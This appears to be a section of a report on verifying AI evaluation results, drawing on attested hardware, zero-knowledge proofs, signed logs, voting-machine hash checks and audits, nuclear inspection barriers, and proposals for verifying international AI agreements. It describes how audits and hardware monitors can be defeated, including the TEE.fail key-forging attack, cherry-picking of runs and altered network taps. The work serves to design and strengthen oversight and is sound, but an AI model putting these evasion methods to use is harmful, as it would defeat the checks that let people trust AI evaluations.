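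The method could also help check a developer's private harness. An auditor could supply answers that people have already marked, and a TEE could certify that the secret scorer gave each the right mark. That would be more useful than a clean Bandit scan, since a secure scorer can still mark answers wrongly.

### Malicious tools and favourable runs

All these designs have a large trusted computing base, the set of components that must be sound for the guarantees to hold. It includes the processor, its firmware, the machine image, the sandbox, the compiler and the audit tools. If the compiler contains a trusting-trust attack, the hardware will measure the compiler correctly and sign a certificate for a program with hidden code.

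Imamura's answer is to make the builder and auditor programs public, preferably with source code that anyone can rebuild. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend building the first image reproducibly from as little code as possible. They also point out that people can use the public log to find and revoke every file built with a tool later found to be malicious. These measures let people find a bad tool only if someone looks for it, and a missed fault in a shared auditor program would be a common-mode failure.

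A certificate can also be true but incomplete. Imamura acknowledges that libraries the program loads when it runs may change after the audit without affecting the program's own measurement. The operator has to attest to these libraries separately.

A developer may also run an audit many times and publish only the best result. Suppose a model has a 22% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and the developer must add safeguards if it solves 40 or more. One run has about a 22% chance of ending below 40. If the model's answers vary independently from run to run, a developer who makes ten runs has about a 92% chance of at least one ending below 40, and the certificate for that run will be genuine.

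Imamura replies that the people who rely on the certificate should specify the audit settings in advance and reject anything else. This stops a developer from choosing an easier test or a more lenient scorer, but not from repeating the approved test. Publishing every result in a log doesn't fully solve this, because the machine's owner can stop a TEE before it reports a bad score. A better rule would be to log the start of each run, limit the number of runs, and treat any run without a result as a failure until the developer explains it.

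### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged the hardware's own signature in an attack called *TEE.fail*. They built a device that sits between a server's memory and the rest of the machine and records the encrypted traffic. It cost less than $1,000, mostly in second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

Recent server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Researchers used these repetitions to recover attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With a stolen key, they could sign a report for any program, whether or not it was running in a trusted execution environment. They also made AI software pass Nvidia's attestation check while it ran with no protection. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside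 a protected virtual machine.

In an audit, a dishonest developer with a stolen key could invent a score and sign it without running the test. The auditor would see a valid signature from a genuine, fully updated chip.

There is no quick fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with a software update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. An older version of Intel's SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic in 2026.

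TEE.fail requires someone to attach a device to the machine, so physical access matters a great deal. An audit on the developer's own servers gives that access to the party with the strongest reason to cheat. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with well-guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check where a processor is located or accept only processors known to be in secure places.

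Neutral hosts may be hard to find in AI. Microsoft rents out machines with TEEs and is an investor in OpenAI, and Google rents out machines and develops its own models. An auditor should choose a host with no stake in the developer under audit and state in the report who had access to the hardware.

Old certificates may also lose their value. When researchers find a serious flaw in a TEE, the chip maker can revoke its approval of the affected version, and certificates issued under that version will no longer pass verification. Someone then has to rerun the audit on repaired hardware, so the developer should keep the exact model file and the auditor should keep the tests, even after the result is signed.

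### The chip maker as a shared supplier

Attested hardware reduces how much the developer and the auditor have to trust each other, but they and the public now have to trust the chip maker. The chip maker designs the isolation, holds the keys behind the signatures and decides which versions to revoke. A mistake or a dishonest employee there could affect every audit run on its hardware. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the data centre, so it could have undermined the result alone.

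To avoid relying on a single hardware maker, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build in TEEs from different companies and comparing the resulting files. If all the files match, users need only one of the companies to be sound, and they don't have to know which. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit in the same way, but warn that each additional TEE is another place from which the weights or tests could leak.

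Suppose three makers each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three TEEs could give a false result is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one could leak secrets is about 14%. TEE.fail is a reason to doubt that the flaws are independent, since Intel and AMD had both chosen the kind of memory encryption that made the attack possible.

Using several makers is even harder for graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues look to Nvidia's chips for tests of larger models, as does Imamura. With its purchase of Hugging Face, Nvidia could supply the hardware, the signature and the site that hosts the tests.

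### Zero-knowledge proofs of results

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't depend on special hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to AI evaluations. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on a public test and computes a proof for each answer that a model with that hash gives that output for that input. Anyone can check the proofs without access to the weights, although the proofs reveal the general type of model.

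| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What must be sound | The chip, its maker, the measured software and the building it is in | The mathematics and the software that makes and checks proofs |
| Can the tests stay secret from the developer? | Yes, if the hardware holds | Normally not, because the developer needs the questions to compute the proof |
| What it can cover | The model, harness and scorer together | So far, mostly the model's calculation and simple scoring |

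A developer can't fake the answers, even on its own machines. But a proof doesn't show that the developer sells the model it tested, so users also need proofs for the answers they receive. South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which users get answers at once and proofs later. To save money, users can demand proofs for only a random sample. If a developer used a different model for 5% of its answers, demanding proofs for 60 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

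The main obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token needs its own proof, so South and colleagues could demonstrate the method only on small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system designed for larger models, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper also presents a much faster method that checks values along one path through the network, but this gives the verifier the weights on that path, which a secretive developer might not accept.

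Proving times have since fallen sharply. *Sable* (November 2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters, which is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because of a better graphics processor. At that rate, a million tokens would take roughly four to seven hours to prove, and probably longer for agents, whose tasks involve long texts. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but a rival system, FlashProve, does, and its rate for a larger model is in the same range. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the approach to commercial APIs.

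Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for heavy work such as building software or auditing code with AI. That is probably still true for a whole evaluation with tools and a sandbox, although *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores such proofs for compilers. For a plain question-and-answer test, the November figures suggest that overhead no longer rules out these proofs. Such a test could combine the two methods, with a proof for the model's answers and a separate check of the scorer.

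### Signed records of results

A cheaper option is to have an outside service sign a record of each run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) argues that researchers should have to submit records they can't later alter or deny. Keita and Homan's tool, K-Veritas, starts the experiment and observes it from outside. It hashes the code, saves what the program prints and records how hard the processors are working. It then sends a hash of the whole record to a separate service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds.

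An evaluator who used K-Veritas could not change logged scores after the run without invalidating the signature. The tool also counts every run it observes, including failed and interrupted ones, which makes bad results harder to hide. Before an AI agent's action takes effect, the tool can record what type of action the agent chose.

Keita and Homan acknowledge several limits of their tool, K-Veritas. A researcher can make trial runs without it, or alter the operating system so that it feeds the tool false information. Anyone who stole the service's key could sign whatever they liked. A faulty scorer would still produce a valid record, and if the model runs behind an API, K-Veritas has access only to the model's answers. The tool therefore makes fraud harder but doesn't rule it out. It takes little effort to use, because the researcher only has to add a short prefix to the usual command.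 Keita and Homan see attested hardware as the next step.

### Published model hashes and escrow

A signed result is of limited use if nobody can later identify the model it refers to. A 2026 proposal would have developers publish a hash for every version of a model they release and include it in the model's name. Developers would run their safety tests in a TEE that records the complete transcripts, and would deposit an identical copy of the model in escrow, with a third party that must release it under conditions set in advance. For example, the copy could be released once openly available models are more capable than the escrowed model in every area of risk that the developer tracks. After its release, outsiders could check the file against the published hash and repeat the tests. Before then, zero-knowledge proofs could link particular answers to the hidden model.

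Escrow would give outsiders the model itself, which neither a TEE nor a proof provides. They could try new tests, read full answers and correct scoring mistakes that nobody had thought of at the time. The prospect of a later check might also discourage a developer from cheating now.

But the check could come years too late to affect the decision to release the model, and the third party would have to protect the model's very valuable weights in the meantime. Repeating the original run exactly would also require software that always gives the same output for the same input, which AI companies don't normally use for their public services. Without it, outsiders could compare only overall scores, and a small difference might be due to chance. The developer would also have to deposit the safety filters and system instructions it used with the model, because the weights alone don't determine what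 users see.

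## Voting machines: a reference build held by a public body

American election officials already use a form of software escrow. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, requires a reference copy of each voting system's software before it grants certification. Officials can then check whether the machines in their counties run the same files. Certification is voluntary for the states, but many have laws that require some compliance with the federal standards, according to the EAC's *Voting System Testing & Certification Program (T&C)* (2026).

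### How a laboratory makes the trusted build

The reference copy comes from a "trusted build" that an accredited laboratory makes from the manufacturer's source code. NIST, the federal standards institute, assesses the laboratories through its accreditation programme, NVLAP. A current certificate from NVLAP (2025) covers source code review, security testing and, under the older voting standards, "witnessed build".

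The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* sets out the procedure. The laboratory first reviews the source code and records a hash of every part of it. (The EAC calls these hashes "file signatures", although nobody signs them.) It then works through four steps:

1. The laboratory completely erases a computer and sets up the build tools on it. The manufacturer may watch, but the laboratory controls the environment. It records a hash of the finished set-up and copies the whole drive.
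2. It confirms that the source code and the set-up still match their hashes, then builds the program. It records hashes of the program and the installation disks, and copies the drive again.
3. It installs the program on the voting system under test and records a hash of every voting system file on every device.
4. It sends a copy of the build to the EAC.

The deposit includes the source code, the finished program, the installation disks, the compiler settings, the build instructions and either the build computer's drive or a virtual machine. The EAC asks for this much because counties often use a voting system for well over a decade. Missing dependencies were the main reason that rebuilds of old F-Droid apps failed, a problem that a stored drive mostly avoids. When a manufacturer later changes a certified system, the laboratory can retrieve the old build environment, check its hash and add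 only the changed files.

In a trusted build, the laboratory's version of the program becomes the official one, and the EAC allows no other "final" build after it. The laboratory doesn't compare its version with one the manufacturer built, as it would in an independent rebuild, so honest builds don't have to produce identical files. But election officials have to trust that the laboratory followed the procedure, since the EAC doesn't require a second laboratory to repeat it.

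They also have to trust the compiler. Operating systems and other commercial products arrive ready-made, and the build has to show that nobody has modified them. That check wouldn't reveal hidden code that was already in the compiler when its publisher released it. In *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies*, VotingWorks, a non-profit that makes voting machines, describes a similar check that compares every outside tool in its build system with a known hash, checksum or digital signature.

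### Who pays the laboratory and who supplies the checking tool

The manufacturer pays the laboratory, so the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) includes rules meant to keep this from affecting the results. A laboratory must refuse any payment that depends on the outcome or isn't directly linked to the testing. Its testers may not own shares in the manufacturer or a direct competitor, and they must declare their assets, debts, gifts and outside work every year. A laboratory can't test a system it helped to develop. If a manufacturer tries to influence a test improperly, the laboratory must report the attempt at once, and the EAC will end the test if it confirms the attempt.

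The EAC allowed conflict-of-interest waivers until March 2026, when it removed them as "not in the best interest of the program" (*Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1*, 2026).

Laboratories are still under some pressure to please manufacturers, because the manufacturer chooses the laboratory and the laboratory may hope for its next contract. The EAC limits this by forbidding manufacturers to change laboratories during a test. Even if a test ends early and the manufacturer resubmits the system, the same laboratory has to test it. A manufacturer that dislikes a strict laboratory can still choose another one for its next product.

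The manufacturer also supplies the tool that compares an installed system with the reference. For software on an ordinary computer, this is typically a bootable disc that checks the hashes of the computer's files. The laboratory must test the tool to make sure it works "as intended", and the EAC may review it. Before certification, the manufacturer sends a letter, which a laboratory official also signs, stating under penalty of law that the tool is available.

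The laboratory builds the software independently and a public body keeps the copy. The weak point is that a county that wants to use the copy depends on a program from the company whose machines it is checking. *Mastering Hash Validation*, the Texas Secretary of State's training slides for election officials, says that the vendor will provide the specific steps for hashing the equipment.

### Dominion's ImageCast X: a machine that reported its own hash

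The ImageCast X is a touch-screen machine from Dominion Voting Systems on which people mark their ballots. It can print a paper record or store votes electronically. In June 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, an advisory listing nine flaws that the computer scientists J. Alex Halderman and Drew Springall had reported.

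One flaw was that the machine itself produced the hash it displayed for checking its voting application. Malicious software could therefore have displayed the genuine application's hash, and an official who compared it with the reference would have found a match. The same flaw affected the machine's exports of its audit log and application, so inspecting exported copies wasn't a safe alternative. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this problem by having the chip, rather than the program, report the hash.

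The first flaw was more serious because the machine also did not check an application's signature against a trusted certificate from the manufacturer, so an attacker could install malicious code. The attacker would have needed physical access to a machine, access to the system that prepares elections, or a way to alter files before officials loaded them. An attacker with access to the system that prepares elections could have spread malicious code to many machines at once.

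CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. It tested only version 5.5-A of the Democracy Suite system, so its advisory relies on Dominion's word that later versions address the flaws. CISA advised officials to install the updates and to use an additional method of checking hashes, which Dominion also recommended. It also told them to audit the paper records by reading the printed text, because an attacker could make a ballot's barcode differ from it.

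### ES&S: a checking script that passed a missing file

In August 2020, Texas examined EVS 6.1.1.0, a system from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), another large manufacturer of voting machines. The state got the certified files directly from the test laboratory, and ES&S staff installed them under the examiners' supervision. Brian Mechler, one of the examiners, then tried the hash check himself. His report, *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (Mechler, 2020), describes three problems.

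The first was a bug in the checking script. The check used two USB drives, one with the files from the voting machine and the other meant to hold the script and the list of trusted hashes. Mechler forgot to copy the list, so the script had nothing to compare with the machine's hashes, but it still reported that the firmware matched.

The script used a common program called diff, which prints the differences between two files. If diff printed no differences, the script reported a match. When one file was missing, diff printed only an error message, on a separate channel that the script ignored, so the script reported a match. Diff also returns the number 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. Mechler wrote that ES&S should have made the script read this number and report a clear failure if either file was missing. He found the same bug in the scripts for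 all the system's scanners and voting devices.

The second problem was with the software that prepares elections and adds up the results. ES&S told customers to compute "golden" hashes immediately after installing it and use them for later checks. These checks could detect a change made after installation but not a bad installation, because nothing connected the golden hashes to the EAC's.

Third, ES&S staff had been doing the hash check for some customers. Mechler called this a conflict of interest "at best" and told counties to do the check themselves, with a second person watching.

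Tom Watson, who examined an earlier version for Texas, had also found the check of the election-management software cumbersome and prone to error. He warned that someone could easily edit the script to print a false report. A county official sees only the message that the files match, and so could not tell a mistake in the script from a deliberate edit.

Texas examined another ES&S system that August, EVS 6.0.3.0. When the examiners asked to run the hash check themselves, the hashes did not match. The news site WhoWhatWhy, which obtained the examiners' reports and internal messages, attributes the mismatch to an installation method that the EAC had not certified. It also reports that the EAC investigated, about 40 days before the November election, whether ES&S's methods could have left touch-screen machines in up to 19 states open to unapproved software. This is evidence of a gap in the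 checks, but it does not show that anyone exploited the gap.

Mechler's report explains how ES&S could repair the script but doesn't mention a corrected version. He asked counties to watch for error messages and said he would not recommend future ES&S releases unless the company substantially improved the hash check. He still recommended certifying this release, because it had counted a mock election accurately and he thought proper procedures would make it secure. Neither his report nor the CISA advisory describes an altered election result.

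Federal certification had not caught the bug. Princeton CITP's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* calls this unsurprising, because testers concentrate on whether a system works when people use it as intended. A checking tool needs to be tested when something is wrong. Before relying on one, a county could give it an altered file, an empty file and no reference list, and confirm that it reports a failure each time. A checker that the manufacturer didn't write, with hashes directly from the EAC or the laboratory, would be better still.

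### Software independence

Even a perfect hash check wouldn't reveal a mistake that the laboratory had missed in the certified software. In 2006, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of NIST, proposed a different goal. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome of the election.

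The definition allows software to have an undetected fault, as long as any wrong outcome it causes leaves evidence that someone could find. A machine that stores votes only in its own memory does not meet the definition, because faulty software could record the wrong vote and leave nothing to compare it with. A scanner that counts paper ballots meets it if officials keep the ballots and someone can recount them. Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger form, in which officials can correct the outcome without holding the election again. The federal guidelines that the EAC adopted in February 2021 require software independence.

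Officials still have to check the paper ballots, but counting them all by hand is slow, so some states use a risk-limiting audit, a method that the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008. Officials examine a random sample of ballots and keep adding to it until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't get that evidence, they count all the ballots. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

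### A worked example of an audit

Suppose a town has 10,000 paper ballots, and its machines report 6,000 votes for Alice and 4,000 for Bob. The officials choose a risk limit of 5%. They use a method called BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012:

1. Start with a number T, equal to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random, read it by eye and put it back.
3. If the vote is for Alice, multiply T by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If it is for Bob, multiply T by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.
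4. Confirm Alice's win if T reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Otherwise draw another ballot, or give up and count them all.

After a votes for Alice and b votes for Bob, T = 1.2ᵃ × 0.8ᵇ. If the first 150 ballots contain 90 for Alice and 60 for Bob, T is about 20.5, and the officials can stop after reading only 1.5% of the ballots.

If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply T by 1.2 or by 0.8, which average to 1. T then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the risk is at most 5%. If Bob really won, the odds are worse than fair and the risk is smaller. For example, if Bob had 55% of the votes, a typical sample of 150 ballots would have about 68 for Alice and 82 for Bob. T would be about 0.003, and the officials would go on to a full hand count, which would show that Bob had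 won.

The machines' totals affect only the two multipliers. If those totals are wrong, the audit may take longer, but the 5% limit still holds. The officials don't need to trust the scanner, its compiler or its hash check. They can choose the ballots with dice rolled in public, and an observer can follow the arithmetic with a calculator.

Audits of close elections need far larger samples. If the machines had reported 51% for Alice and the report was correct, the audit would take about 15,000 draws on average. That is more than the number of ballots in the town, so a full hand count would be easier. Georgia faced this problem in November 2020, when most of its in-person voters used the ImageCast X. The final margin in the presidential race was about 0.24%, and BRAVO would need roughly a million ballots to audit a race that close. The state instead counted all of its nearly five million ballots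 by hand. The count confirmed the winner and found several thousand votes that some counties had left out of their first totals.

An audit can confirm the wrong winner if someone has added, removed or replaced paper ballots, so CISA also asks officials to review the chain of custody and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters. When a machine prints the ballot, the audit also depends on voters checking the printout. In a mock election whose results were published in 2020, Matthew Bernhard, Halderman and colleagues changed one choice on every printout. Without prompting, only about 7% of voters reported the error to a poll worker. Hand-marked ballots are therefore better evidence, because voters record their choices on paper without relying on software.

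In AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent to the box of ballots is a complete set of stored transcripts, which a person or a separately written second scorer can score again. Rescoring catches scoring faults without the auditor having to know whether they come from a bug, a tampered scorer or a bad dependency. It can't catch tampering with the run itself, such as a developer serving a weaker model, and it can't reveal missing transcripts. A list of the tasks would expose a gap within one run, but not a whole run that the evaluator left out, so the auditor needs a count of the runs from another source, such as the model provider's request records. Transcripts are also weaker evidence than hand-marked ballots, because the harness writes them and nobody checks them first, as a voter can check a ballot.

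## Nuclear inspection equipment: tools that neither side trusts

Election officials can count ballots by hand if they doubt a scanner, but nuclear inspectors have no similar check because they aren't allowed to look at the object they are inspecting.

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some warheads and invites another country to confirm it. The inspector needs evidence that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A radiation detector could provide it, because the plutonium or enriched uranium in a warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons. But the full measurement would reveal details of the weapon's design, which every nuclear state keeps secret. Showing them to a country without nuclear weapons would also break the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

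The host (the country with the warheads) fears that the detector will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has altered it to accept a fake warhead. Yet one of them has to supply it. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser points out that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the site can make the machine show a green light whenever it wants.

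### Certification and authentication

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains the terms arms-control specialists use for each side's assurance. *Certification* is how the host becomes confident that the equipment won't reveal secrets. (The word has a different meaning for voting machines.) *Authentication* is how the inspector becomes confident that the reported result is true.

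Satisfying either side alone is fairly easy. Satisfying both is harder because whoever has the equipment last could change it, so each side wants to be the last to examine it in private. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz defines a device's provider as whoever last had sole control of it. If that was the host, the inspector must treat the device as the host's, even if it came straight from a shop.

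By that definition, inspectors have often used the host's equipment, even when it wasn't called that. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it in its own building between visits. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes certification as a prime opportunity for the host to tamper with equipment.

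The host insists on complete confidence in the equipment, while the inspector must accept "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why this is less unfair than it sounds. Most inspection treaties are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position will soon be inspecting the other country. Either side can also veto the equipment's design. But MacArthur and colleagues assume that both countries are committed to the agreement, so their argument doesn't cover the hosts that an inspector would most want to catch.

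### The information barrier

An information barrier processes the secret measurement internally and shows only an agreed result, usually a green or red light. An *attribute* system checks agreed properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. A *template* system compares the measurement with one from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector might choose that warhead at random from those already mounted on missiles. A template system can use a simpler detector and takes minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the template, which is secret.

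The barrier also hides the information that would help an inspector detect cheating. An expert might notice something odd in a full radiation spectrum, but a green light looks the same whether or not someone has altered the machine.

Testing the machine on known samples is difficult because the samples would have to contain kilograms of nuclear material, and they would belong to the host and stay in its building. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how an inspector could insert a sample without the host knowing which one it was. They suggest using a generator that imitates the detectors' signals, though this would leave the detectors untested.

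Researchers have worked on information barriers since about 1990. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) conclude that none has yet satisfied both sides at once.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to design a barrier together, the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to collaborate on this kind of research. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), a report to a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, describes the first version. Each country built a prototype from the same design, using ordinary commercial parts. The device showed a green or red light and then deleted its data. It was modular, so the inspector could ask the host to swap any part before use and then examine the removed part.

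The two countries tested the prototypes in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear state called Torland and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania. The inspectors followed an imaginary bomb through several days of dismantlement, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. They used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. The inspectors also added glitter in glue to their seals and photographed the random pattern so they could recognise them, but some of the seals later peeled off the painted walls.

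Both teams reported high confidence in the result, but the exercise didn't test whether the equipment could be trusted. The host supplied everything the inspectors used in the secure area, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. The barrier also couldn't show that the object was a bomb of the declared type when it first arrived. The Initiative calls this the "initialisation problem" and had no technical solution.

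A later exercise took place in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2015) reports that the organisers told the host team to put security first and not to volunteer help. The inspectors received no plans of the building and couldn't work out how the host might fool the detector. They left without a suitable inspection strategy.

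The same report explains why the friendlier exercise may have produced too much confidence. It distinguishes confidence, which comes from evidence, from trust, which is a belief about another party's intentions. Inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. An auditor who has worked with the same developer for years could make the same mistake.

The team later adapted the barrier to measure plutonium and tried it on real samples at Dounreay, in Scotland. It also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code to find out which was easier to authenticate. Ada is easier to read, but its users have to trust a compiler, while assembly code needs only a much simpler translation program. The tiny, readable seed from which Guix builds its compilers has the same advantage. In 2015, the Initiative still described its barrier as a research tool that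 would be hard to use in a real inspection.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes an alternative to joint design, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side would also bring its own device for reading the result. The inspector would still have to check that the host's hardware ran the program faithfully.

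### Processors from the 1970s

Most barriers use processors too complicated for anyone to examine fully. One American system ran Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser used Linux in their first attempt. For their second, they chose an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor.

They give two reasons for trusting such an old chip: it has so little computing power that hiding extra functions in it would be hard, and its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planned a back door for an inspection system that nobody had yet imagined. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors, so an inspector has something to compare it with.

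The device uses the template method. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares each group's count, M, with the template's count, T:

χ² = sum of (M − T)² / T over the 12 groups

If the template has 10,000 counts in one group and the new measurement has 10,200, that group adds 4 to the total. A count of 11,000 would add 100, the limit Kütt and Glaser chose for rejecting an item. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured the pair 150 times. The two sets of results were clearly distinct. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes.

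This is good evidence that an old computer can do the job, at least with small laboratory sources. The argument from age is weaker because it doesn't cover the whole device. Kütt and Glaser had to design two new circuit boards to connect the detector, and every measurement passes through one of them. They published the designs, but an inspector would still have to check that the boards matched them. The 6502 is also still in production, so a host could try to pass off a new, altered chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chips with X-rays or confirming their age.

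*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) argues that old computers "ease but do not eliminate" the problem, because someone still has to authenticate the stored software. It proposes a barrier made from analogue electronics, which run no program. In its demonstration, the method distinguished a depleted-uranium fake from an item made of highly enriched uranium, but small differences in the item's position could cause errors.

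### Random selection

Inspectors can also check equipment by choosing it at random. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues describe the basic method in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*. The host examines several supposedly identical units in private, then presents them to the inspector, who picks one to use and takes others home to dismantle. The host never loses control of the unit that measures the warhead, and the inspector can privately examine units that should be the same.

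Suppose the host supplies 10 units, and the inspector uses one and dismantles 5 of the other 9. If the host has altered 5 of the 10, the inspector has a 50% chance of using an altered one. If that happens, the other 9 include 4 altered units and 5 clean ones, and only one of the 126 ways to choose 5 of them avoids every altered unit. The chance that the host succeeds undetected is therefore 0.5 × 1/126, or about 0.4%.

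If the host alters only one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use that unit, and dismantling the others will then reveal nothing. The table assumes that dismantling an altered unit always exposes it.

| Units altered, out of 10 | Chance that the inspector uses an altered unit and finds nothing | Chance that the inspector finds an altered unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
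| 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 100% |

A cheating host should therefore alter just one unit. Dismantling all nine spare units wouldn't reduce the host's 10% chance of success, but would raise its risk of exposure from 50% to 90%. Dismantling only four would let the host raise its chance of success to 11% by altering two units.

Supplying more units helps only a little unless the inspector also dismantles more. With 100 units, the host's best chance of success falls to 1% if the inspector dismantles 50. If the inspector dismantles only 5, the host could alter 16 and have a chance of about 7%.

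Repeated visits make regular cheating very risky. Suppose the host brings 10 new units to each of five visits and always alters one. The host has a 3% chance of avoiding exposure across all five visits, and a one in 100,000 chance of getting an altered unit into use every time. But a host that needs to get an altered unit into use only once, and stops when it succeeds, has about a 16% chance of doing so before the inspector catches it. The inspector must also choose again at each visit, because if the two sides kept using the first unit and it was altered, the host would benefit at every visit.

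These figures depend on the inspector's skill. If dismantling an altered unit revealed the change only half the time, the host's chance with five altered units would rise from 0.4% to about 12%. The inspector also has to make sure nobody changes or swaps a unit after the selection, which is difficult when the chosen unit stays in the host's building. Random selection can't reveal a flaw in the agreed design, because every unit would have it.

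Cost is another obstacle. Los Alamos National Laboratory advises using random selection only when necessary, because it is complex and expensive. MacArthur and colleagues suggest building detectors from small modules, so that the inspector can take home a few modules instead of whole machines.

### Proposals for agreements on AI

Countries that agreed to limit or test powerful AI systems would face a similar problem. Each would want to check the other's data centres without exposing its own models, data and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes six largely separate ways to check. Two of them involve attaching devices to AI chips. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things like power use. The inspector could then look for signs of undeclared work.

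The country under inspection would worry that the devices could spy on it or sabotage its chips. Baker and colleagues propose methods much like those used in nuclear inspection. Both countries would use the same simple, open-source design, which they might develop together. The host country would scan the devices, dismantle a random sample and limit what data could leave. The inspector would use suppliers it trusts, put the devices in cases that would reveal tampering, and then inspect a random sample of the cases.

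Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspector supplies and operates. The host would supervise its use and control everything that left the building, so each side would control the part that worries it most. This arrangement relies less on AI chips' security features than the TEE designs for audits do. Baker and colleagues are wary of those features, and cite an Intel report of 55 flaws found during 2024 in such technologies from Intel and AMD.

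To check a claim about how a developer trained a model, the inspector might rerun randomly chosen parts of the training. The simplest way is to use the same kind of chip as the host, but those chips could contain back doors. The host could instead convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware, or the inspector could imitate the host's chips in software, although one expert warned that imitating them would cost about 10,000 times as much.

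Random selection works better for network taps than for a warhead detector. A single altered detector could pass a fake warhead. An altered tap would hide the work of very few chips, whereas Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months. Suppose a country has a million taps, one for each chip, and has altered 5,000. An inspector who dismantled 600 taps at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered tap, if the examination always revealed the change. The inspector would have to choose from taps already in use, because the host could otherwise alter them after the check.

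Inspectors also need to know that the chips and devices they see are the ones on the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that ordinary serial numbers won't stop a determined cheat. It suggests identifying each chip by a secret key or by tiny physical differences, and estimates that this could be ready in one to three years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that many advanced chips already in circulation have no special features for verification.

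These are still mostly plans. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and they expect it to remain possible to evade hardware-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

### Sampling for hardware, hashes for code

Random selection is useful because two circuit boards from the same design can differ. Two copies of a program with the same hash are effectively identical, so an auditor would learn no more from examining five such copies of an evaluation harness than from examining one.

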